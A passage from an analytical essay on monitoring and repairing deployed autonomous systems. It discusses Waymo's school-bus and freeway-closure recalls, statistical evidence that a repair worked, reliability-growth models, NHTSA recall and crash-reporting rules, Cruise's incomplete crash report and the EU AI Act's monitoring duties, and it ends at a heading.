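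Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December. However, Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's total had reached 24 illegal passes by 20 January. One of the January incidents involved a bus on a route for students with special needs.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents found in the first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 in the recall, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

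NHTSA's finding shows that the violations continued after the update, but they may have become less frequent, because the period after the update was longer than the period before it. If there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 25 in the first 16 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, even though the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 1.6. NHTSA's notice gives no counts, so we can't tell from it whether the rate fell.

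### How long a clean record has to be

In November 2025, Waymo's cars were committing an average of 1.5 school-bus violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. If violations happen independently at a steady rate of λ per week, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is

P(none) = e^(−λ*t*).

With λ = 1.5 and *t* = 2, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5%. Two weeks without a failure after an update would therefore be fair evidence that something had changed.

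Two clean weeks would be poor evidence of how much the rate had changed. An update that only halved it would produce two clean weeks 22% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at least tenfold, to 0.15 a week or less, the district would need 20 clean weeks, because e^(−0.15 × 20) is about 5%. This is the rule of three again, applied to weeks instead of test runs.

Twenty weeks is more than half a school year, and even a good repair can fail the test. An update that reduced the rate exactly tenfold would have only a 5% chance of getting through 20 weeks without a violation, and one that reduced it a hundredfold would have a 74% chance. Allowing some violations would make a good repair more likely to pass, but the test would take longer. To show a tenfold reduction, the district would need about 32 weeks if it allowed one violation and about 42 if it allowed two,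 which is longer than a school year.

By this standard, Austin's count from that winter could not show whether the cars had improved. The district's total rose by four between 1 December and 20 January. Excluding two weeks of winter holiday, that period had about five weeks of school, in which the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations. If the rate had not changed, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing four or fewer.

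Waymo's later claim rests on a better record. It covers about 32 weeks, from the end of March to early November 2026, or 20 without the 12-week summer holiday. That is just long enough to show a tenfold reduction in Austin if the cars there met as many buses as before and the district was just as likely to catch a violation. But Waymo counts citations, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. The safety specialist Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because buses there carry automatic cameras, while reports in Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car.

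It is also unclear which repair caused the improvement. The clean period began about four months after Waymo finished installing the recall remedy, so later changes to the software, or to how remote assistants work, may have mattered more than the remedy.

### Holidays, fleet growth and new versions

Engineers can't learn whether a school-bus repair worked from a week when school is out, or from a week when the cars happened to meet no school buses, which is harder to spot. A larger fleet will usually meet more buses. NHTSA estimated that about 2,000 Waymo vehicles were in use in October 2025, and by November 2026 the company was recalling 4,488. If a fleet meets twice as many stopped buses as before but is half as likely to fail at each one, it commits the same number of violations per week, so the weekly count doesn't show that the repair worked. If the company instead sent its cars down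 streets without bus stops, the count would fall even though the defect was still there.

The weekly count of violations depends on both *p*(*s*), how often the situation comes up, and *f*(*s*), how often the system fails in it. Checking a repair requires *f*(*s*), which is the number of violations divided by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how remote assistants decide whether a car may drive on. The request came about six weeks before the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

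Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires a rate of violations per encounter with a school bus. In December 2025, Waymo said that its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record might be ten times worse. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so drivers in Austin break this law too, but one incident doesn't establish the rate for people or for robotaxis.

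A 20-week record will usually include several software releases, so if violations stop halfway through, the repair under test may not be the reason. One remedy is to run the old and new versions at the same time, under the same weather and school calendar. Waymo's fleet did this for 12 days in November 2025, during a staged rollout of the update. But at 1.5 violations a week, Austin could expect only two or three violations in those 12 days from both versions together, far too few for a comparison.

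Engineers can tell sooner whether a repair worked by counting a milder event that happens more often. Suppose the cars made 30 false starts a week, in which they began to move towards a stopped bus and then braked. A tenfold reduction would leave about three, and the difference would be obvious within a week. This works only if the false starts have the same cause as the violations. In January the car waited correctly until it received an answer, so a count of false starts would have missed the problem.

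Engineers can also stage the situation. A team could park a school bus with its lights flashing and make 300 approaches in a few days, and 300 successes would show that the failure rate in those conditions is below 1%. But the staged conditions have to include whatever affects the result. On 12 January, that included other drivers streaming past the bus and a remote assistant under some pressure to reply.

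Protecting people from a defect can conflict with finding out whether it is gone. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have prevented nearly all further violations, but also nearly all the encounters with school buses that could show whether the update worked. Koopman says that Waymo refused, and suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. A safety driver can brake before the car passes a stopped bus, and the company still learns that the software would have passed it.

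### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

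On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones from the next lane into freeway lanes under construction. According to Waymo, the software either had not recognised the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The Phoenix cars had missed signs for planned closures. A remedy that made such closures better known would not have stopped a car from steering between cones to avoid something else.

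Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. In its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, the company promised software improvements only in general terms. In the amended filing of 2 July, it specified that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June.

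Waymo's cars were having trouble with closed lanes again by autumn, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a closed construction area near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the department noted these incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways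 in other states, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the company was still working on a remedy. The second concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished the software update for the second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

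If no car entered a closed lane in the 14 weeks from 25 June to 1 October, the June repair might easily have looked like a success. Waymo's recall filing lists 13 events from April and May. Freeway service had been running for about 26 weeks by then, so events averaged one every two weeks. At that rate, the chance of 14 weeks without an event would be e^(−7), or less than one in a thousand, so Waymo could have been very confident in its repair.

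But the 13 events happened on only three days. They weren't independent, because one badly marked closure can affect every robotaxi that reaches it that evening. If engineers count days instead, the old rate was three in 26 weeks, and the chance of 14 clean weeks if nothing had improved is about 20%. This figure is rough because Waymo mentions other events without listing them and restricted its freeway driving for part of the period. It is still a much better estimate than one in a thousand, and it suggests that 14 clean weeks were very weak evidence that the repair worked.

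Whether the October incidents come from the old defect or a new one depends on how broadly we define the defect. Waymo's June recall addressed cars that failed to recognise construction zones or gave other hazards too much weight. If the software did neither in October, the June repair may have held, and the cars have a different defect with the same result for workers in the closed lane. A regulator has good reason to prefer the broad definition, under which the repair failed, because its concern is whether cars stay out of closed lanes. Engineers need the narrow definition to know what to fix.

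### Models of how defects run out

These two histories could belong to a system nearly free of serious defects or to one that will keep producing them. Since the 1970s, engineers have used reliability-growth models to tell such cases apart. They record when each failure happens, repair its cause, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend the curve into the future. Butler and Finelli used this kind of calculation to estimate that a flight program would need 23 repairs.

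An early model comes from Jelinski and Moranda's *Software Reliability Research* (1972). It assumes that a program starts with *N* defects, that each one causes failures at the same rate φ, and that engineers remove each defect perfectly the first time it causes a failure. After *i* repairs, the failure rate is

λ = (*N* − *i*)φ.

Every repair lowers the rate by the same amount, and after *N* repairs the program never fails again.

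Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, assume that early repairs help more than late ones. Each repair lowers the rate by a constant percentage of what is left, so that after time *t* the failure rate is

λ(*t*) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θ*t*),

where λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ is the share of the remaining rate that each repair removes. This rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the number of repairs grows without limit.

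Suppose a new robot fleet has ten failures a week. In the first model, the fleet has 100 defects, each causing a failure every ten weeks on average. In the second, each repair removes 2% of the remaining failure rate.

| Time in service | Jelinski–Moranda: repairs so far | Jelinski–Moranda: failures per week | Musa–Okumoto: repairs so far | Musa–Okumoto: failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 93 | 0.74 | 91 | 1.6 |
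| 52 weeks | 99 | 0.06 | 122 | 0.88 |
| 104 weeks | 100 | under 0.001 | 154 | 0.46 |

After half a year, engineers would have made almost the same number of repairs under either model. Over the next year and a half, they would make about seven more under the first and 63 more under the second. If the owner would accept one failure every ten weeks, the fleet would reach that level in 46 weeks under the first model and in about nine and a half years under the second.

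The second pattern is to be expected if some defects are much rarer than others, because the common ones appear first. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM found very large differences in how often faults caused failures in several of the company's products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years on one machine. Only around 2% would cause one at least every five years. IBM knew about the rarest faults because so many customers ran the same software. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about twice a year on 10,000 machines.

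In a program with 1,000 faults, 20 might each cause a failure every five years and 340 might each cause one every 5,000 years. The 20 common faults would together produce four failures a year, and the 340 rare ones would produce 0.07. Adams concluded that customers should generally not install repairs for the rare faults as a precaution, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Repairing one of the 340 prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If one repair in 100 introduces a fault that causes a failure every year, repairing a rare fault adds an average of 0.01 failures a year, 50 times as many as it prevents.

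This advice suits office computers better than cars. Adams counts all failures alike, but a rare fault in a robotaxi might kill somebody. Rare faults also turn up more often in a large fleet. With 4,488 cars, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of driving by one car will turn up about once a year. Still, Adams gives a good reason not to rush out a repair for every oddity in the fleet's records. The August 2025 update showed that changing one component can affect others.

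Adams's data also suggest that widely used software has more rare defects than anyone will ever find. If so, debugging could end only when the owner accepts a failure rate below some limit, nobody changes the program, and people always use it in the same way.

### New releases and new cities

Reliability-growth models usually assume that repairs succeed, that repairs and releases introduce no new defects, and that the system's surroundings stay the same. But few companies leave a robot's software or tasks unchanged. In the school-bus case, an ordinary release introduced the defect, the repair left other causes in place, and the fleet grew throughout.

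A small change to the first model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the number of new defects that releases introduce each week, and suppose that engineers still remove each defect after its first failure. The number of defects *N* then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *r* − φ*N*.

The number of defects present, *N*, stops changing when φ*N* = *r*. Since φ*N* is the failure rate, the fleet's weekly failures eventually equal the number of defects its developer introduces each week. If releases bring one new defect every two weeks, the fleet will settle at one failure every two weeks, however good the engineers are at repairs. Making each defect cause failures a tenth as often doesn't lower this long-run rate, because ten times as many defects accumulate. About five will be present at any time if each causes a failure every ten weeks, and about 50 if each causes one every 100 weeks.

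This model is too pessimistic in one respect, since engineers can also find defects by testing before anyone suffers a failure, which lowers *r*. But it shows that debugging can go on forever if the developer keeps changing the product, even without an endless supply of strange events in the world. Freezing the software would stop that source of defects, but it would also prevent the company from repairing known defects or adding new kinds of work.

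Each release also weakens the evidence from earlier driving. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made them drive past school buses. Koopman argued that the defect was either old, in which case Waymo had not known about it or had not acted, or new, in which case the earlier miles had been driven by different software and could not be used to predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports the second explanation.

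Some evidence from before an update still applies, so engineers don't need to treat every release as a new car. If an update changes only the predictions, the miles driven before it are still good evidence about the brakes and probably about the cameras. Engineers would like to discard only the evidence that the change affects, but entanglement makes it hard to know which evidence to discard. For example, few people would have guessed that better traffic predictions would require retesting how a car waits at a bus stop.

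The strictest approach counts only the miles driven by the current version. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in October 2025, so a version in use for four weeks would drive eight million. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that is more than enough to show that the cars have reported crashes and injuries no more often than human drivers, provided none occur in those miles. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, about 34 times as many. A fleet several times larger would get there sooner, but not within a month.

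New places have a similar effect because they change *p*(*s*). Most of Waymo's first 100 million miles could provide little evidence about closed freeway lanes, since the company didn't offer freeway rides until four months after reaching that total. It extended them to Miami in May 2026, the same month seven cars drove between the cones, and to Austin in September. Zhao and colleagues' calculations for a second city show how many more clean miles such an expansion can require.

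### Fewer crashes, and the same failures again

In September 2026, Waymo said that its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. In December 2025, it had reported 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. If the 95% and the 88% measure the same thing, the cars' rate fell from 12% of the human rate to 5% in under a year, but the two figures may use different definitions or benchmarks.

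Both are the company's own figures. The benchmark matters a good deal, because people don't report every minor crash and driving on a city street differs from driving on a rural road. In an independent analysis of federal crash data, the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). This partly supports the company's figures, but it is a trend over time and doesn't show how the cars compare with people. The same article says that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road. Crashes can triple while the crash rate falls, for example if a fleet drives four times as far and its rate drops by a quarter.

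A fleet can also have a low crash rate while defects keep coming back. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has five. If a defect then makes the robotaxis pass a stopped school bus once every million miles, and one in 1,000 of these violations ends in a serious crash, the defect adds 100 violations and 0.1 crashes over 100 million miles. The fleet's total rises from 5 to 5.1 crashes, still about 95% below the human figure.

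So Waymo's crash rate, even if accurate, is almost no evidence about whether the cars stop for school buses. A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether it would be worth accepting worse behaviour in a few rare cases in exchange for many fewer deaths overall. It probably would be if those were the only options, but an operator can usually also restrict the cars where they do badly. In November 2026, when Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, it stopped driving on freeways and kept its service running on other streets.

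Restrictions can also lead to deaths, since some passengers will make the same freeway trip with a human driver. To weigh these risks, California would need Waymo's crash rate on freeways, including the risk to construction workers, and the rate for human drivers on the same roads. The reduction on freeways could be much smaller than the 95% average across all kinds of road, or larger.

It also takes a long time to see from crash rates that an update has made things worse. A fleet that has five serious crashes per 100 million miles and drives two million miles a week has one about every ten weeks. If an update doubled that rate, ten weeks of driving would bring two crashes on average instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus defect within weeks because they were counting how often their cars passed a stopped bus, which had not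 yet injured anyone.

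## Who must keep watching, and what they must report

Waymo's engineers could count the school buses its cars had passed because the company writes the software, runs the cars and keeps the recordings. For many robots, no single company does all three. Ultra, for example, runs packing robots on models from Physical Intelligence. Suppose one of them works in a third company's warehouse and starts putting the wrong chargers in boxes. Physical Intelligence can retrain the model but may never see the boxes. Ultra can watch the robot but may not be able to change the model, and the warehouse gets the complaints. Unless a contract or a law makes someone responsible for putting this information together, each company can reasonably assume that another is doing it.

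People with no contract often notice failures first, as reporters in Atlanta and the school district in Austin did. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless-car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says a police officer in Austin had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car. A firefighter can see that a car is blocking the road but can't read its logs or change its software.

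### The recall duty, applied to software

Carmakers in the United States must tell NHTSA about any safety defect and repair it for free. NHTSA (2016) counts software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment, so this duty covers a learned driving policy. The 2016 document is nonbinding guidance that explains how the agency interprets the law and the court decisions on it.

NHTSA can establish a defect from a part's failure record alone, if the part fails a significant (more than trivial) number of times in normal operation. To decide what is significant, the agency considers the failure rate, the rates of comparable parts, how important the part is, and how much harm its failures do. Nobody has to know why the part fails, so a company can't postpone a recall by arguing that nobody understands its neural network. If engineers know the root cause of a hazard, a defect exists even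 if no failure has resulted.

A recall also requires an unreasonable risk to safety. This usually means the defect will probably cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. For a hazard as serious as an engine fire, even a very small number is enough. A robotaxi can therefore have a defect even if its overall crash rate is low. NHTSA also plans tests of how automated cars should behave, which would give developers more written requirements to meet. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency would keep handling individual incidents through recalls and enforcement.

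NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days after either the company or the agency decides it is safety-related. The report must identify the affected vehicles, describe the defect and its risk, estimate what share of the vehicles have it, set out the remedy, and list the events that led to the decision. The manufacturer can supply some of these details later. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer doesn't act, and can seek civil penalties if it fails to report.

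The five days start when the company decides that a problem is a safety defect, not when the first failure occurs. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) describes Waymo software that could cause cars to hit chains and gates. Waymo had repaired all 1,212 affected systems by 26 December 2024 but reported the recall on 12 May 2025, 137 days later. It may still have met the deadline if it didn't make that decision until May. But other developers whose cars might have the same weakness had to wait months for the notice.

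The regulation also covers only vehicles that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". This wording fits a car sold to a customer better than a robotaxi that its developer still operates. A company might try to use it to avoid filing, though Waymo files recalls for its own fleet.

### Should a software fix count as a recall?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, complained in 2023 that the word "recall" was anachronistic for an update sent over the air. He had a point about the word, since recalls like Waymo's school-bus recall didn't require anyone to take a car anywhere. Counting recalls can also make a company that often repairs its fleet look worse than one that repairs nothing.

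A more serious problem is that recall duties can discourage developers from looking for hazards. A known cause can count as a defect before anything has gone wrong, so a developer that searches hard may owe more recalls than one that doesn't look. If each of the roughly 950 problems that testing found in Koopman's heavy-tail example led to a recall, NHTSA might struggle to find the few most important notices.

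The unreasonable-risk requirement prevents much of this. Developers may update their software every week, and most updates never become recalls. But the developer, which has an interest in the outcome, is the first to judge which updates should.

A software recall is valuable mostly for the record it creates. Outsiders know from Waymo's recall chronology that a release in August 2025 made its cars drive past school buses. The recall also gave NHTSA a specific remedy to examine when violations continued. Updating the software without a recall would have provided neither the chronology nor the documented remedy. A recall also restricts sales, since a manufacturer that has notified NHTSA of a defect may not sell new vehicles with that defect until it has repaired them.

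There is a good case for changing the name but only a weak one for dropping the duty. A shorter form might be enough for a minor defect that the company has already repaired, if it still included the chronology. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), NHTSA scheduled a workshop for 5 November 2026 on how to speed up recalls. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency is also preparing voluntary guidance that should cover over-the-air updates and remote operation, while recalls and crash reporting stay in force.

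### Crash reports

A company's duty to report a crash doesn't depend on whether it has decided that its product is defective. The current rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to automated driving systems and to "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road at all times.

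A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of learning about it if the system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person, or an air bag opened. For automated driving systems, a crash is also serious if a vehicle needed towing afterward. Companies must also report less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month if the crash probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

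A news story or an unverified complaint is enough to start the reporting period. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The previous version gave companies only one day to report the worst crashes and required an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency's own follow-up often came several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about notable crashes. NHTSA estimates that the longer deadline and other cuts reduced the time companies spend on the reports from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

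One of those cuts lets a single company report a crash on behalf of the others involved, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA had found that duplicate reports were of little use and sometimes confusing. The change is sensible when the first report is accurate, but a second report can include details the first left out.

The order's main gap is that it covers only crashes. A robotaxi that passes a school bus without touching anyone, or stops in front of a fire engine, doesn't trigger a report. NHTSA can investigate such events but has to hear about them some other way. The order also applies only on public roads, so it doesn't cover robots in warehouses or homes.

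Raw counts of reports can also mislead. According to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters story from the end of 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by then. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road and collects more crash data as they drive. If two companies each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 95 because it monitors its cars more closely and the other learns of only 40, the first will look more than twice as dangerous.

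President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order because it demanded "excessive" data, but the government kept it. Consumer Reports welcomed that decision in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, but objected that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that report too few crashes.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask the agency to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would need these details to tell a regression from an old defect, or a failure of the policy from use in the wrong conditions. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much anyone can learn from the redacted records.

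### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise filed its report with NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, but left the dragging out of both that report and the ten-day update. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had played a video of the crash in meetings with officials and relied on it to show what happened. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff didn't mention the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

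The omission could have hidden the defect that was easiest to repair. An engineer at NHTSA would have concluded from the first report that another driver had thrown a person in front of the car, a collision few cars could have avoided. But Cruise's software had made the car pull over, and the company could change that behavior. It recalled 950 cars in November to do so. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over the false report. General Motors announced the end of the robotaxi business that December.

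The problem was that Cruise held the best evidence and chose how to present it. A faster deadline would not have helped, since the incomplete report arrived on time. Cruise had also contacted the agency informally, and that was not enough. Regulators could require companies to hand over the complete recording of a serious crash, from well before the impact until the car has stopped for good, which regulators could then compare with police and fire records. Companies would have less room to decide which part of a crash counts. The recordings would also show more of what passengers and passers-by were doing, so access would need limits.

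### Smaller penalties in California

Suspending every permit stops a whole service, including the parts that work well, so a regulator may hesitate to do it over one defect. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 allow targeted restrictions instead, such as limits on where a company's cars may drive or how many it may run. The November ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways was this kind of restriction.

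California's police can now also cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had no driver to ticket. These citations add to the record whether or not the company has recognised a failure, and they cover violations that don't end in a crash. According to Mondaq, the US Department of Transportation also treats a traffic violation as possible evidence of a safety defect. However, most violations on quiet streets will go uncited because nobody will see them.

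### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act gives monitoring duties to both the developer and the operator of a high-risk AI system. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must monitor the system in use and inform the provider, and sometimes the authorities, when something goes wrong.

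Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. These deadlines matter for learned systems because finding a cause can take much longer than 15 days.

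The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A provider whose robot retrains itself overnight could break this rule by accident. Saving a copy of the version that failed would help preserve the evidence. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include taking the product off the market.

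These duties have little practical effect yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars fall under the EU's separate vehicle rules, so Articles 72 and 73 don't apply directly to robotaxis. An agent that gives customers too many discounts would probably not count as high-risk.

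The United Nations has been preparing international rules on automated driving that include requirements to monitor vehicles in service and report on them. According to Mondaq, NHTSA is helping to shape a 2026 global technical regulation. Such a regulation binds manufacturers only once a country brings it into its own law. In the United States, companies' reporting duties therefore still come from the recall rules and the crash order.

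### What practitioners say they do

All these duties depend on somebody in the company looking for failures. The evidence on how companies do this comes mostly from interviews and surveys, which record what people say about their work.

*Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) is based on 61 complete replies to a 2015 survey of robotics developers. Most watched their robots through visualisation tools and log files, and rarely used automatic fault detectors or dashboards. Some reported that their systems ran for only minutes or a few hours between failures, others for days or weeks. The survey left the environment off its list of failure causes because it isn't a defect in any component, but eight respondents added it. Because 86% of the respondents were university researchers or doctoral candidates, the results provide little evidence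 about commercial fleets.

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems in areas including self-driving cars and chatbots. The engineers retrained models often, kept old versions to fall back on, and added simple rules to catch known errors. Some teams took turns being on call for failures. These methods are much like those used in ordinary software operations, and they require somebody with the time to carry them out.

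In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations to decide whether to deploy a hypothetical computer-vision model or deal with its failures first. The practitioners followed very different procedures, often missed certain kinds of bug, and mostly didn't use debugging tools from research. The exercise ended at the decision to deploy, but if experienced people disagree about when a model is ready, different companies will release systems with different defects.

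*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 detailed case studies of software agents. It found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the biggest difficulty in development. Short runs are a sensible precaution because a person can check ten steps more easily than a hundred, but they also make the agent's safety depend on how carefully that person checks.

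### People who wait for rare events

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, many such misses were hasty answers that people corrected when they had the chance, but a robot's supervisor may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

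Robots that work well fail much less often than one time in 100. If a robot packs an order every two minutes and fails once in 1,000 orders, a supervisor working eight-hour shifts will see a failure about once every four shifts. Even the better robot in Wang and colleagues' study, whose mistakes people rarely missed, failed far more often than that.

A more reliable robot can still be safer even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a robot fails ten times in 10,000 orders and its supervisor misses 30% of the failures, which leaves three undetected. If engineers cut the failures to one in 10,000 and the supervisor, now bored, misses half, an average of 0.5 go undetected. That is a sixfold improvement, but a company that assumed its supervisor would still miss only 30% would expect a tenfold improvement, to 0.3, and would underestimate the remaining risk.

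Speed is an additional problem for drivers who supervise a Level 2 system. A car at 65 mph travels about 58 metres in the roughly two seconds that the operator of the Sirius robot arm needed to react. Telling drivers to stay alert makes them responsible for the failure without making them react faster.

Remote assistants avoid some of the boredom because the car calls them only when it needs help. They can still be wrong, as the one in Michigan was about the school bus. A company can measure how often they are wrong by mixing staged questions with real ones. If its assistants answered 47 of 50 staged questions about school buses correctly, their error rate would probably be between 1% and 17%, which is too high for a car to rely on a single answer when children may be crossing.

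Outsiders have little information about how often remote staff intervene in self-driving vehicles. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies for this figure, and School Bus Fleet reports that all of them refused to give it. His investigation also found that a substantial share of Waymo's remote workforce has no US driving licence, and that the delay between car and assistant varies widely among companies. Each company sets its own limit for a safe delay.

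## When repair after deployment comes too late

Monitoring and reporting help only if a company can still do something useful once it learns of a failure. Learning from failures after deployment is acceptable when somebody notices the failure, its harm is limited, the company can undo the harm or compensate for it, and engineers can find the cause before the failure recurs widely.

A care robot that sorts a patient's pills might leave out one blood-pressure tablet in twenty. The patient feels no different, and the robot records no error. The first sign may be a stroke a year later, which a doctor may well attribute to age, in which case nobody learns that the robot needs repair, however cheap the repair would be.

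A limit on harm has to hold even when nobody is monitoring the agent. If a shopping agent can spend at most $50 a day, a defect that takes a week to discover can cost its user no more than $350. An agent with unrestricted access to the user's savings could lose all of them on the first day.

Compensation works well for a crushed jar but badly for a death, because the person who died cannot receive it. Strictly requiring that harms be compensable would rule out ordinary cars as well as robotaxis. For risks to life, people usually use a weaker test: whether the system makes death less likely than whatever it replaces.

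The fourth condition is hardest to meet when every copy in a fleet has the same defect. Suppose 10,000 household robots share a defect that makes them leave a stove on, and each robot encounters the trigger once in ten years on average. If the trigger is a particular kind of pan, the fleet has about 1,000 failures a year. A developer that takes a week after the first failure to repair the defect will see about 19 failures in that time. If the trigger is a date that the software misreads, nothing happens for years, and then on one evening all 10,000 robots leave the stove on. The average failure rate is the same, but engineers have no early failures to learn from.

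Sharing software also helps, because one repair fixes every robot. The developer could reduce the risk of a simultaneous failure by running a different version on half the fleet, but only if the two versions don't share the defect.

### The first critical try

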